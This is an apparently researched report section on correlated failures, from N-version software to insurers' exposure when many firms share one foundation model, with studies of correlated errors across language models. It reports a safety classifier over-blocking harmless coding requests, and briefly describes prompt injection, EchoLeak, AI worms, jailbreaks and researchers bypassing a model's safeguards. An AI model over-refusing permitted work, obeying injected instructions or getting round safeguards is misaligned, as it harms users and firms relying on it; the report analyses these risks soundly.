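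They could also cite a replication, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 versions from four universities and again rejected independence. The project's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that the success of redundant hardware need not carry over to software, because physical wear can cause independent failures but design faults may not.

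The evidence did not support assuming that failures were independent. The critics could still be right that better development methods reduce joint failures, since neither side had run a controlled comparison of methods and nearly all the programmers in these experiments were students.

Redundancy helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote failed about 40 times per million inputs on average, compared with 700 for a single version. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about once per million inputs. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6 to 0.02 per cent.

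### Why independent programmers make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They supposed that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that input x causes a failure in a version chosen at random from all those that programmers might have written. The average of θ over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a typical version.

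If two programmers work independently, the probability that both versions fail on a given input x is θ(x)². To get the overall probability of a joint failure, we average this over all inputs:

average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative, so independently written versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match that prediction only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise they fail together more often, even if the programmers never communicated or used the same textbook.

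Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, with a failure probability of 0.1, and no version ever fails on the others. Then p is 0.001, and the joint failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. This is the same as in the two-channel example with a β of 0.1. But the models disagree about what happens when we add a third version:

| Probability that all versions fail | Independent | Beta-factor model | Eckhardt–Lee model |
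|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three versions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, even a hard input causes only one version in ten to fail, so adding a third version still helps. An engineer can't determine which model is right from data on pairs of versions alone.

The Basel formula for loans has the same structure, with the state of the economy in place of the input. In both cases, variation in the shared condition produces the joint failures.

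The model may be too optimistic if the versions also share a flawed specification. Every programmer who followed it correctly would then make the same mistake, and θ would be close to 1 on the affected inputs.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to developers who use different methods on purpose. One team might calculate an answer with geometry and another with algebra, and each method would have its own hard inputs. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under the two methods, the probability that both versions fail is

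p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each method, and each fails only on a tenth of those. If the same inputs are hard for both, the joint failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If half of the hard inputs are shared, it is 1 in 20,000. It falls to the independent level of 1 in a million only when 1 per cent of the hard inputs are shared, and to zero when none are. The methods must therefore have almost entirely different weaknesses to provide most of the benefit of diversification.

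Mixing methods still makes sense when they are equally good. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the joint failure probability of a mixed pair can't be higher than the average of the joint failure probabilities for two A versions and for two B versions. But if B is much less reliable, two A versions may be better than one of each.

In practice, nobody knows θ for every input. Using another programming language may change the code without changing which inputs are hard. Different technology can also introduce new errors. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who look after more kinds of equipment have less practice with each.

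Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have renewed interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap to write. The lower cost does not show whether the models tend to fail on different inputs.

### Partial credit with a limit

Engineers usually give a backup some credit, but less than independence would justify. Under the IEC checklist, β can't fall below 1 per cent for sensors, even if the engineer answers yes to every question. A second sensor therefore can't make the system more than 100 times as reliable. To get near that limit, the engineer needs specific evidence of separation, such as different measuring principles or cables that follow different routes.

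A limit makes most sense where the reliability target is too strict to test. Knight and Leveson note that, in practice, American aviation rules allow critical systems no more than one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, the pair meets the target. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures also disable the other (a β of 1 per cent), the pair misses the target by a factor of about 100.

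β would have to be below about 0.01 per cent to meet the target. An engineer would need around 30,000 recorded failures to show this with 95 per cent confidence, even if none of them had affected more than one channel. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such levels, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace them.

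A more modest claim, such as that β is below 10 per cent, is much easier to check. About 30 failures, none with a shared cause, would be enough, provided they came from channels and conditions like those in the new system.

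## How one foundation model can cause losses at many firms at once

An engineer setting β for a pair of valves asks what could make both fail and how often that would happen. An insurer with policies on many AI products has to ask the same about the models those products use. A provider's servers can go down, an update can make a model worse, and an attacker can find a weakness that every copy has. A model can also give the same bad advice for years before anyone notices, and its maker or a government can take it off the market. These events differ so much in speed and reach that a single correlation could hardly describe them all.

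According to the University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), which announces a joint study with Zurich Insurance Group, AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, reports that the study draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It separates concentration, where firms depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where different systems fail in similar ways without a common provider. (Correlation in the capital formulas covers both.)

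### How concentrated business use is

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes business use of AI as concentrated among a few foundation-model providers, but gives no market shares. An insurer needs to know each provider's share of its own policies, which may differ from the market's. An insurer that specialises in law firms, for example, could have nearly all its policies dependent on one provider even if the wider market were evenly divided. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two policies picked at random depend on the same provider. EIOPA used the same sum to measure how concentrated an insurer's risks were. The chance is 30 per cent with four providers at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and 52 per cent with one at 70 per cent and three at 10.

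Counting suppliers can overstate how diversified firms are in their use of AI. Anthropic sells its Claude Fable 5 model directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so four firms with four different suppliers may all depend on the same model. Many more may use it without knowing, inside software they bought from another company. The Zurich study therefore advises companies to map their AI dependencies beyond their direct suppliers.

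Two customers of one provider may use different models. A fault in one model might then affect only one customer, while a failure of the provider's servers could affect both. An insurer would have to group its policies differently for each kind of event.

### Outages

When a provider's servers fail, the products that send requests to them stop working almost at once. The firms that run those products lose sales or pay staff who can't work, and their customers may lose money too. A firm that runs a copy of a model on its own computers is not affected.

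Short outages are common. BlueMatrix, a software vendor, lists three OpenAI outages in about three weeks, on 13 December, 26 December and 3 January. It also cites more than 1,100 outages that the monitoring service StatusGator recorded over four years. That is about one every 32 hours, so most were probably brief or partial. Neither figure includes the cost of the outages.

The cost depends on how long each firm can manage without the model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms that use one provider. Twenty of them lose money from the first hour, 30 can do the work by hand for four hours, and 50 have a fallback that lasts a day. Each firm loses 1 unit an hour once it can no longer manage without the model.

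| Length of outage | Firms with a loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | 40 |
| 8 hours | 50 | 280 |
| 48 hours | 100 | 3,480 |

The two-day outage is 24 times as long as the two-hour one and costs 87 times as much. A record of two-hour outages would suggest to an insurer that four firms in five are safe. The insurer would discover the mistake only in a year with the kind of large losses that its capital is meant to cover.

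A fallback may also offer less protection than it appears to. If many firms plan to switch to the same second provider, the sudden demand could overload it, and both providers may rent servers from the same cloud company. Leung and colleagues note that a second source helps only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal".

### Faulty updates

The best-known recent example of a faulty update involved cybersecurity software, not AI. Cueto recounts that the update disabled about 8.5 million devices around the world in 2024. The firms that lost money had little in common except the software.

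An AI provider that runs its model on its own servers can undo a bad update in one place, which should be much quicker than repairing millions of separate machines. But the problem may take longer to notice than a crashed computer, because a model that has become worse at reading contracts still writes fluent answers. Leung and colleagues give the example of an update that makes a model invent facts in response to one class of prompts. A firm that never sends such prompts would lose nothing from that update.

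Firms also adopt updates at different times. Some keep using an older version until they have tested the new one, and a firm that has fine-tuned its own copy may stay on the old weights even longer. These delays give the provider time to find a fault in the new version while it affects only some customers. They help less if the provider soon retires the old version, or if the change is in a filter that every request passes through.

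Anthropic made a change of that second kind in the summer of 2026. It gave Fable 5 a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer would therefore notice the change far more than someone who used Fable 5 to draft letters. Fable 5 passes each blocked request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, so the programmer would still get an answer.

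### Security weaknesses in every copy

An attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI tool will read. Leung and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that attackers could exploit without the user clicking on anything.

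The weakness leads to a loss only in some deployments. Leung and colleagues use a rule from the programmer Simon Willison, who argues that an AI agent is open to data theft if it can see private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can send information out. If any one of these features is missing, the theft fails. For example, a chatbot that answers questions from a public price list has no private data to steal. If each feature were present in half of an insurer's 100 deployments, independently of the others, 12 or 13 deployments would have all three. The real number is probably higher, because an assistant that handles someone's email needs all three to do its job.

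Shared defences can make firms more likely to suffer losses at the same time. Filters catch about 95 per cent of known attack patterns, according to Leung and colleagues. If 100 firms had filters with unrelated weaknesses, a typical attack would get past the filters at about five of them. If all 100 relied on the filter that came with the model, an attack that got past it at one firm could get past it at all the others.

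An attacker still has to reach each target, so the losses may be spread over days or months, and the provider can protect the remaining firms with a single repair. The victims may also include firms that don't use the model, because a criminal with a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) can use the model to attack anybody. An insurer that counted only the policyholders that use the model would miss those losses.

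### Errors of judgement that surface slowly

A model can also keep working normally while making the same mistake for all its users, such as misreading a common lease clause or underestimating how serious a symptom is. The tenants and patients lose first, then the firms that relied on the model lose when those people complain or sue, and the firms' insurers pay later. The Zurich study predicts that patterns like this will emerge through claims, complaints, regulatory action or litigation at otherwise separate organisations.

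The delay lets the losses build up. Suppose 100 firms each use a model for 10,000 decisions a year, the model gets one decision in a thousand wrong in the same way, and the first claims arrive after two years. By then the firms have made about 2,000 bad decisions. The claims may take several more years to settle, but the insurer has to set aside money for all the affected policies once it understands the error, so losses that built up slowly can still use up its capital in one year.

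Most of a model's mistakes may not cause losses at many firms at once. Leung and colleagues class hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, as largely independent from one deployment to the next. An invented court case in one lawyer's brief doesn't make another lawyer's brief wrong. The researchers are less sure about bias, where a model may treat the same group unfairly at every firm that uses it.

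Human checks should help, but how much depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 100 firms, and each firm's reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of catching it. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the answer gets through at about 20 firms and rarely at more than 30. But one bad answer in five might look so plausible that it gets through at all 100 firms, while every reviewer catches the other four. An average of 20 firms would still miss each bad answer, and each firm's error rate would be the same, but the insurer would need far more capital to cover losses at all 100 firms at once.

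*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay for a risk prize, argues that the second pattern is a real danger. It says that employees defer to AI outputs even when the AI is wrong, so they make the same mistakes at the same time, and that AI hiring tools choose people who think alike.

Insurers may share the errors of the firms they cover. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes how a language model could read claim notes and help an insurer estimate what each claim will cost. The insurer fits a separate actuarial model to its own claims, which may correct some of the language model's consistent errors, such as always overstating a certain injury. That correction may stop working when an update changes what the language model's outputs mean, and the insurer may not notice for years because final claim costs can take that long to become known.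 Blier-Wong warns that reusing the same models makes insurers dependent on shared predictions and providers. If an insurer and its policyholders rely on the same model, one error could both cause a group of claims and lead the insurer to set aside too little to pay them.

### Withdrawal of a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government banned all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

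The two products run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

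Fortune (2026) reported that a Commerce Department letter on 26 June allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again but left Fable 5 restricted. Bove (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) says the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day, 19 days after the order.

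The order affected users unequally. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, found that some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview version, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, which let many firms go back to what they had used the week before.

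The case is a mild test because few businesses can have rebuilt their work around Fable 5 in three days, even though Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawing a model that firms had relied on for a year could cost them much more. A government might also act against a whole provider rather than one model, as the US Department of Defense did earlier in 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

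In this case, a reported security weakness led to the withdrawal, and the repair led to more of programmers' requests being blocked. An insurer that modelled weaknesses, withdrawals and bad updates as independent risks would have given itself a diversification credit for events that were causally linked.

### Common cause and contagion

All these events can be common causes, in which one fault directly harms many firms. Contagion differs in that one firm's failure leads to the next. For example, if an AI system at a haulage company breaks down, a factory may run out of parts even if it uses a different model or none at all. Spreading policies across several models protects an insurer against a fault in any one of them, but it may do little to limit losses like the factory's, which depend on who supplies whom.

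The two can add to each other. Suppose a shared fault disables 10 firms and each failure triggers an average of m further failures. As long as m is below 1 and the firms are numerous, the expected total is

10 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 10 / (1 − m)

This is 20 firms if m is 0.5 and 100 if m is 0.9.

A shared model can itself increase m. Leung and colleagues list AI worms among the threats to insurers. These are malicious instructions that spread from one AI system to another. Suppose a worm works on only one model, and each infected system sends it to three others at random. If that model runs 20 per cent of all systems, m is 0.6, and one infection leads to an average total of 2.5, including the first. If it runs 40 per cent, m is 1.2, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of targets or someone stops it.

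*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines a common cause and feedback in a model of financial markets. Its measure of systemic risk multiplies the share of traders who use AI, the correlation between the AI systems' signals, and the strength of the feedback from predictions to the market, then divides the product by a term that depends on how many traders use AI. The measure is zero when there is no feedback, even if every trader acts on the same signal. Those traders could still all lose money on the same bad prediction, so an insurer would have to count that loss separately.

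It can be hard to tell whether failures have a common cause or spread from one agent to another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on one model and 600 of them break the same rule. Each might have done so separately because the agents and their tasks are similar, which would be a common cause. But if the agents could message one another, some may have broken the rule because others did. An insurer then couldn't treat the 60 per cent as an estimate of how often separate copies of the model fail together.

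### How far a shared fault reaches

Leung and colleagues argue that if a foundation model fails, every firm that uses it faces the conditions for a claim at the same time. But they accept that a provider's outage or reversed update may not closely match insured losses. A firm can face these conditions and lose nothing if it notices the error, has a fallback or uses the model only for minor tasks. Leung and colleagues add that their concern would look exaggerated if a serious failure at a provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

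The earlier example of 100 deployments shows how much this matters. The shock still comes in 0.6 per cent of years, but this time it disables each deployment only with a certain probability, its reach, and does so independently once it has happened:

| Reach of the shock | 99.5% VaR | Diversification credit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0% |
| 50% | 48 | 52% |
| 30% | 29 | 71% |
| 10% | 13 | 87% |

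With no shock, the VaR would be 11. A shared model whose faults reached only a tenth of its users would therefore add very little to the requirement. Fine-tuning, human checks and fallback systems could all justify a credit if they limited faults to about that share of users.

But an insurer can't rely on the average reach. Suppose it is 30 per cent because most shocks reach 10 per cent of the deployments and about two in nine reach all of them. The VaR is then 13 instead of 29, because a shock that reaches every deployment happens in only 0.13 per cent of years. When one happens, the insurer still loses 100. The outage example had the same pattern, since the fallbacks that protected most firms for two hours had all run out after two days.

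## How far different models make the same mistakes

An insurer loses less when one model fails if the products it covers are built on several developers' models. But developers train on much of the same data, so the diversification credit should depend on how often their models fail together.

The question goes back to a 2021 paper by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises that paper's finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave overall welfare lower than less accurate but independent judgements would.

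Suppose two firms each hire one person from a pool that contains a single outstanding candidate. A human recruiter recognises the candidate 60 per cent of the time and an algorithm 80 per cent. If each firm uses its own human recruiter and the two judge independently, the chance that one of the firms hires the candidate is 84 per cent, because the second recruiter may notice someone the first one missed. If both firms use the algorithm, the chance is 80 per cent, because if it misses the candidate for one firm, it also does for the other.

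Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 40 per cent chance of hiring the candidate with the algorithm and a 36 per cent chance with a recruiter. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and have a 40 per cent chance each, although they would have had 42 per cent each if both had used recruiters. If they used two equally good algorithms that made independent mistakes, the chance that one of them hires the candidate would rise to 96 per cent. Researchers have since measured how close models from different developers come to making independent mistakes.

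### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 349 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and 71 models from Helm, a testing project at Stanford. All the models on each leaderboard had answered the same multiple-choice questions, about 12,000 on Hugging Face and 14,000 on Helm. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

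On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched only 33 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Some matches are hard to explain. Google's Text Unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

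Accuracy was the strongest predictor of agreement on Helm. The researchers' regression gives an agreement rate of 60 per cent for two average models from different companies. The rate rises by only 2 percentage points if the models come from the same company, but to about 74 per cent if both are instead one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8. A firm that uses the two best models as backups for each other may therefore have chosen a pair whose remaining mistakes are unusually alike.

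Shared mistakes are also a problem for a firm that uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had given it.

For an insurer, the agreement rate leaves out two things. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. It also misses cases where different wrong answers can both lead to a claim, as when two models recommend different but equally harmful doses of a drug.

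Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of CVs with job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. In the simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of this overlap in rejections is not error, since 20 good recruiters would also turn down many of the same unsuitable people.

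More recent tests of legal knowledge and programming have given similar results. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Fifteen independent models that were each right 80 per cent of the time would have reached more than 99 per cent by voting. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

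*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests whether programs written by language models fail independently, as Knight and Leveson did for programs written by students. Majority voting among the AI-written programs produced less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and no combination of models did better than the best single model. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. Redundancy can still be worth having. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

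### Correlations between developers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some outcomes might have been in the models' training data, but leaving out 154 suspect questions raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

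At a correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Spiro concludes that they behave like a single oracle with some noise added.

That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose the answer to half of all questions is yes, and two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other, with an average of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts are usually too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, but a fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same questions. A better sign of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by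 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by scoring answers only as right or wrong. Ten copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone, and increasing the number of copies to 40 didn't help.

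The researchers then compared four small models from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM). The average error correlation was 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. Changing the developer therefore removed a good part of the correlation but far from all of it. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the correlations. Each trial had only 50 questions.

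*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 practical calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65. It takes a more hopeful view of them, since partly different weaknesses could make a combination of models more robust than any one model. The table shows the highest effective number that any quantity of models could reach if every pair had the measured correlation:

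| Source | Task | Error correlation between different models | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting | 0.74–0.82 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Choosing the true answer | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| *The ORCA Benchmark* | Practical calculations | 0.38–0.65 | 1.5–2.6 |

The forecasting figures include the effect of the shared outcome. None of the three tests measured losses.

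### A result that an audit overturned

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (June 2026) reported that pairwise correlations understate how often many models fail together. It tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model got the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent) wrong. A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlations of all the pairs predicted 2.3 per cent, so joint failure seemed to be 2.25 times as common as the correlations implied. That prediction already allowed for correlated errors. If the models' errors were independent, all 67 would almost never fail on the same problem, because the models are fairly accurate.

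The project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), reported in September that an audit had overturned this finding by tracing all 17 cases to faults in the evaluation. In one case the test had cut an answer short, and in the other 16 the grading was defective. Some reference answers, such as "x=5", were in a form that no response could match. After the corrections, there were no problems that every model got wrong. The audit also found no such question in tests of harder mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The only one left was among 124 questions from a general-knowledge test, and reviewers judged it ambiguous.

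The corrected result doesn't show that models fail independently. With no cases in 330, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. If only one model out of 67 gets a problem right, an insurer whose customers use the other 66 could still face losses across all those customers.

Faults in a test can look like common-mode failure, because a defective question counts against every model at once. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore separates real model errors from grader errors, where the evaluator rejects a correct answer, and benchmark errors, where the question or its reference solution is wrong.

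Defective test questions distort the measured correlation more as models improve. Suppose 2 per cent of questions are defective and two models are marked wrong on them whatever they answer, but their mistakes on the sound questions are unrelated. If each model is wrong on 20 per cent of the sound questions, the recorded errors have a correlation of 0.07. If each is wrong on only 1 per cent, the correlation is 0.66, although the models are no more alike than before. This may account for part of what Kim and colleagues found about accurate models. Where the answer key is wrong, two good models will both choose the correct answer, and both will be marked as making the same mistake.

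The paper's mathematical argument doesn't depend on the faulty data. As with backup software, figures for pairs can't determine how often three or more models fail together, so an insurer has to count those joint failures directly. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are fully independent, they fail together 12.5 per cent of the time. But the same pairwise figures can arise when either none or exactly two of the models fail each time, so the three never fail together. They can also arise when either exactly one or all three fail each time, and the joint failure rate can then be 25 per cent.

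### Difficult questions and the choice of baseline

AI models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, the same explanation Eckhardt and Lee gave for human programmers. Suppose two unrelated models each get 10 per cent of the easy half of a test wrong and 50 per cent of the hard half. Each is wrong on 30 per cent of the test overall, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9 per cent of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 13 per cent, which gives a correlation of 0.19.

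An analyst who knows only the overall error rates would conclude that the two models agree too much, but allowing for difficulty would explain all of the excess agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much such conclusions depend on whether the analyst allows for difficulty. Raghavan had co-written the 2021 paper, and Garg had worked with Kim on the leaderboard study.

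Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data using item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Most of the excess correlation on Helm disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Some excess correlation remained on Hugging Face, where the models fell into two groups. These groups matched the models' developers and families better than they matched skill in particular subjects, so the researchers conclude that there is some monoculture among those models.

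The method can also hide monoculture, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the questions they all miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, even though they probably share much of their training. The correlation appeared only as they added other developers' models, some of which could answer questions that OpenAI's could not. The models on Helm may therefore be close to independent, or so alike that the data can't reveal it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They advise researchers to justify their baseline in advance and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable ones.

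*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline than Kim and colleagues. Tieman and Markou ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers, then measured how far the pair's agreement exceeded what that estimate would predict.

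They also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would have the most excess. They ran pairs of the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts through a file-compression program, which saves more space when two texts share more patterns. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), the excess was 0.167 for the pairs of models whose replies were most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

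The link is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou's baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so shared difficulty may still account for part of the excess, but it is less likely to explain why the excess was only half as large for the least similar pairs. Some pairs of models seem to be better backups for each other than other pairs are, though nobody can say exactly how independent any pair is.

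An insurer can leave researchers to settle whether models fail together because their training is similar or because a question is hard. It pays for the joint failures either way, and adding more models removes neither cause. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds that shared difficulty sets a floor on a group's errors, much as the shared part of a loss limits how far diversification can reduce risk.

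But every model in a benchmark answers the same questions, whereas an insurer's customers mostly ask different ones. If two firms each draw their own question at random from the test with easy and hard halves, both get a wrong answer 9 per cent of the time, the rate expected if their errors were independent. Shared difficulty matters to the insurer when a hard case, such as a new tax rule or a new kind of fraud, reaches many firms at about the same time. The measured correlations are most relevant in those cases and probably overstate how closely errors are linked at firms that do unrelated work.

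### Which causes the experiments isolate

Researchers suspect several causes of shared mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that developers train on overlapping public text, start from the same base models or train on other models' outputs (distillation), and evaluate their models with the same tests. It cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors. It therefore treats a difference in vendor as weak evidence that models fail independently, and recommends remeasuring the correlation between their errors whenever a model changes.

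Spiro suggests overlapping data, similar tuning and similar architecture as causes of the shared errors, but does not try to separate them. Across five topics, the models' errors followed much the same pattern as human forecasters' errors from before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may therefore have picked up these biases from human writing in their training data, though five topics are too few to establish this.

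Kim and colleagues' regression links a shared architecture to more agreement, but it can't show that the architecture is the cause, because models with the same base architecture may also share training data or even starting weights.

The clearest experiment is by Begin and colleagues, who studied preference optimisation. In this stage of tuning, the developer shows a model pairs of answers with one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make the better one more likely. They compared versions of Tulu 3 from just before and just after this stage. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 with 70 billion. In another model it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model was barely better than guessing beforehand.

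This shows that preference tuning makes copies of one model fail together more often, but it doesn't show that tuning makes different developers' models alike. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong on each question. Its copies make uncorrelated errors. If it is always wrong on the same 40 per cent of questions, its accuracy is the same but its copies' errors are perfectly correlated. Tuning may simply move a model from the first state towards the second by making its answers more consistent. Consistent with this, Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation between the errors of Llama copies from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy, by making the model choose its words more randomly.

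To learn whether tuning also makes different developers' models more alike, researchers would have to compare several developers' models with one another before and after tuning. None of these studies isolates the effect of overlapping data, architecture or distillation on models from different developers.

### Training models to fail separately

Cohen and colleagues study mathematically whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their benchmark is a set of models each trained on a separate dataset. If one such model has probability q of being wrong on a case, k of them all fail with probability q^k.

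One reason different models make the same mistakes is that they are trained on the same incomplete data. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a small group whose loan applications need different treatment. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from that group. Every model trained on that dataset could then reject the same creditworthy applicants, and training more models on it would not help. With 5,000 people the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7 per cent, and getting it below 0.1 per cent takes about 7,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing more data as the developer lowers γ, the joint failure rate they will accept. The amount needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ.

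The outlook is better if errors come from chance in the training itself. Training programs use random numbers, for example to set a model's initial weights, and an unlucky draw can lead to a mistake that another draw would have avoided. The theorem covers training methods that are replicable, meaning that with the same random numbers but a fresh dataset, the model's answer on a given case changes with a probability of at most ρ. If a single run has a probability q of being wrong on the case, and q is below one half, then k runs on the same dataset all fail with a probability of at most

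(2q + √ρ)^k

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have drawn. If q is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, then for at least nine datasets in ten, the chance that three runs all fail is at most 0.8 per cent. For three models with separate datasets, the chance would be only 0.0125 per cent. Replicable training also needs a great deal of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing a larger dataset among the models when the developer needs only a few.

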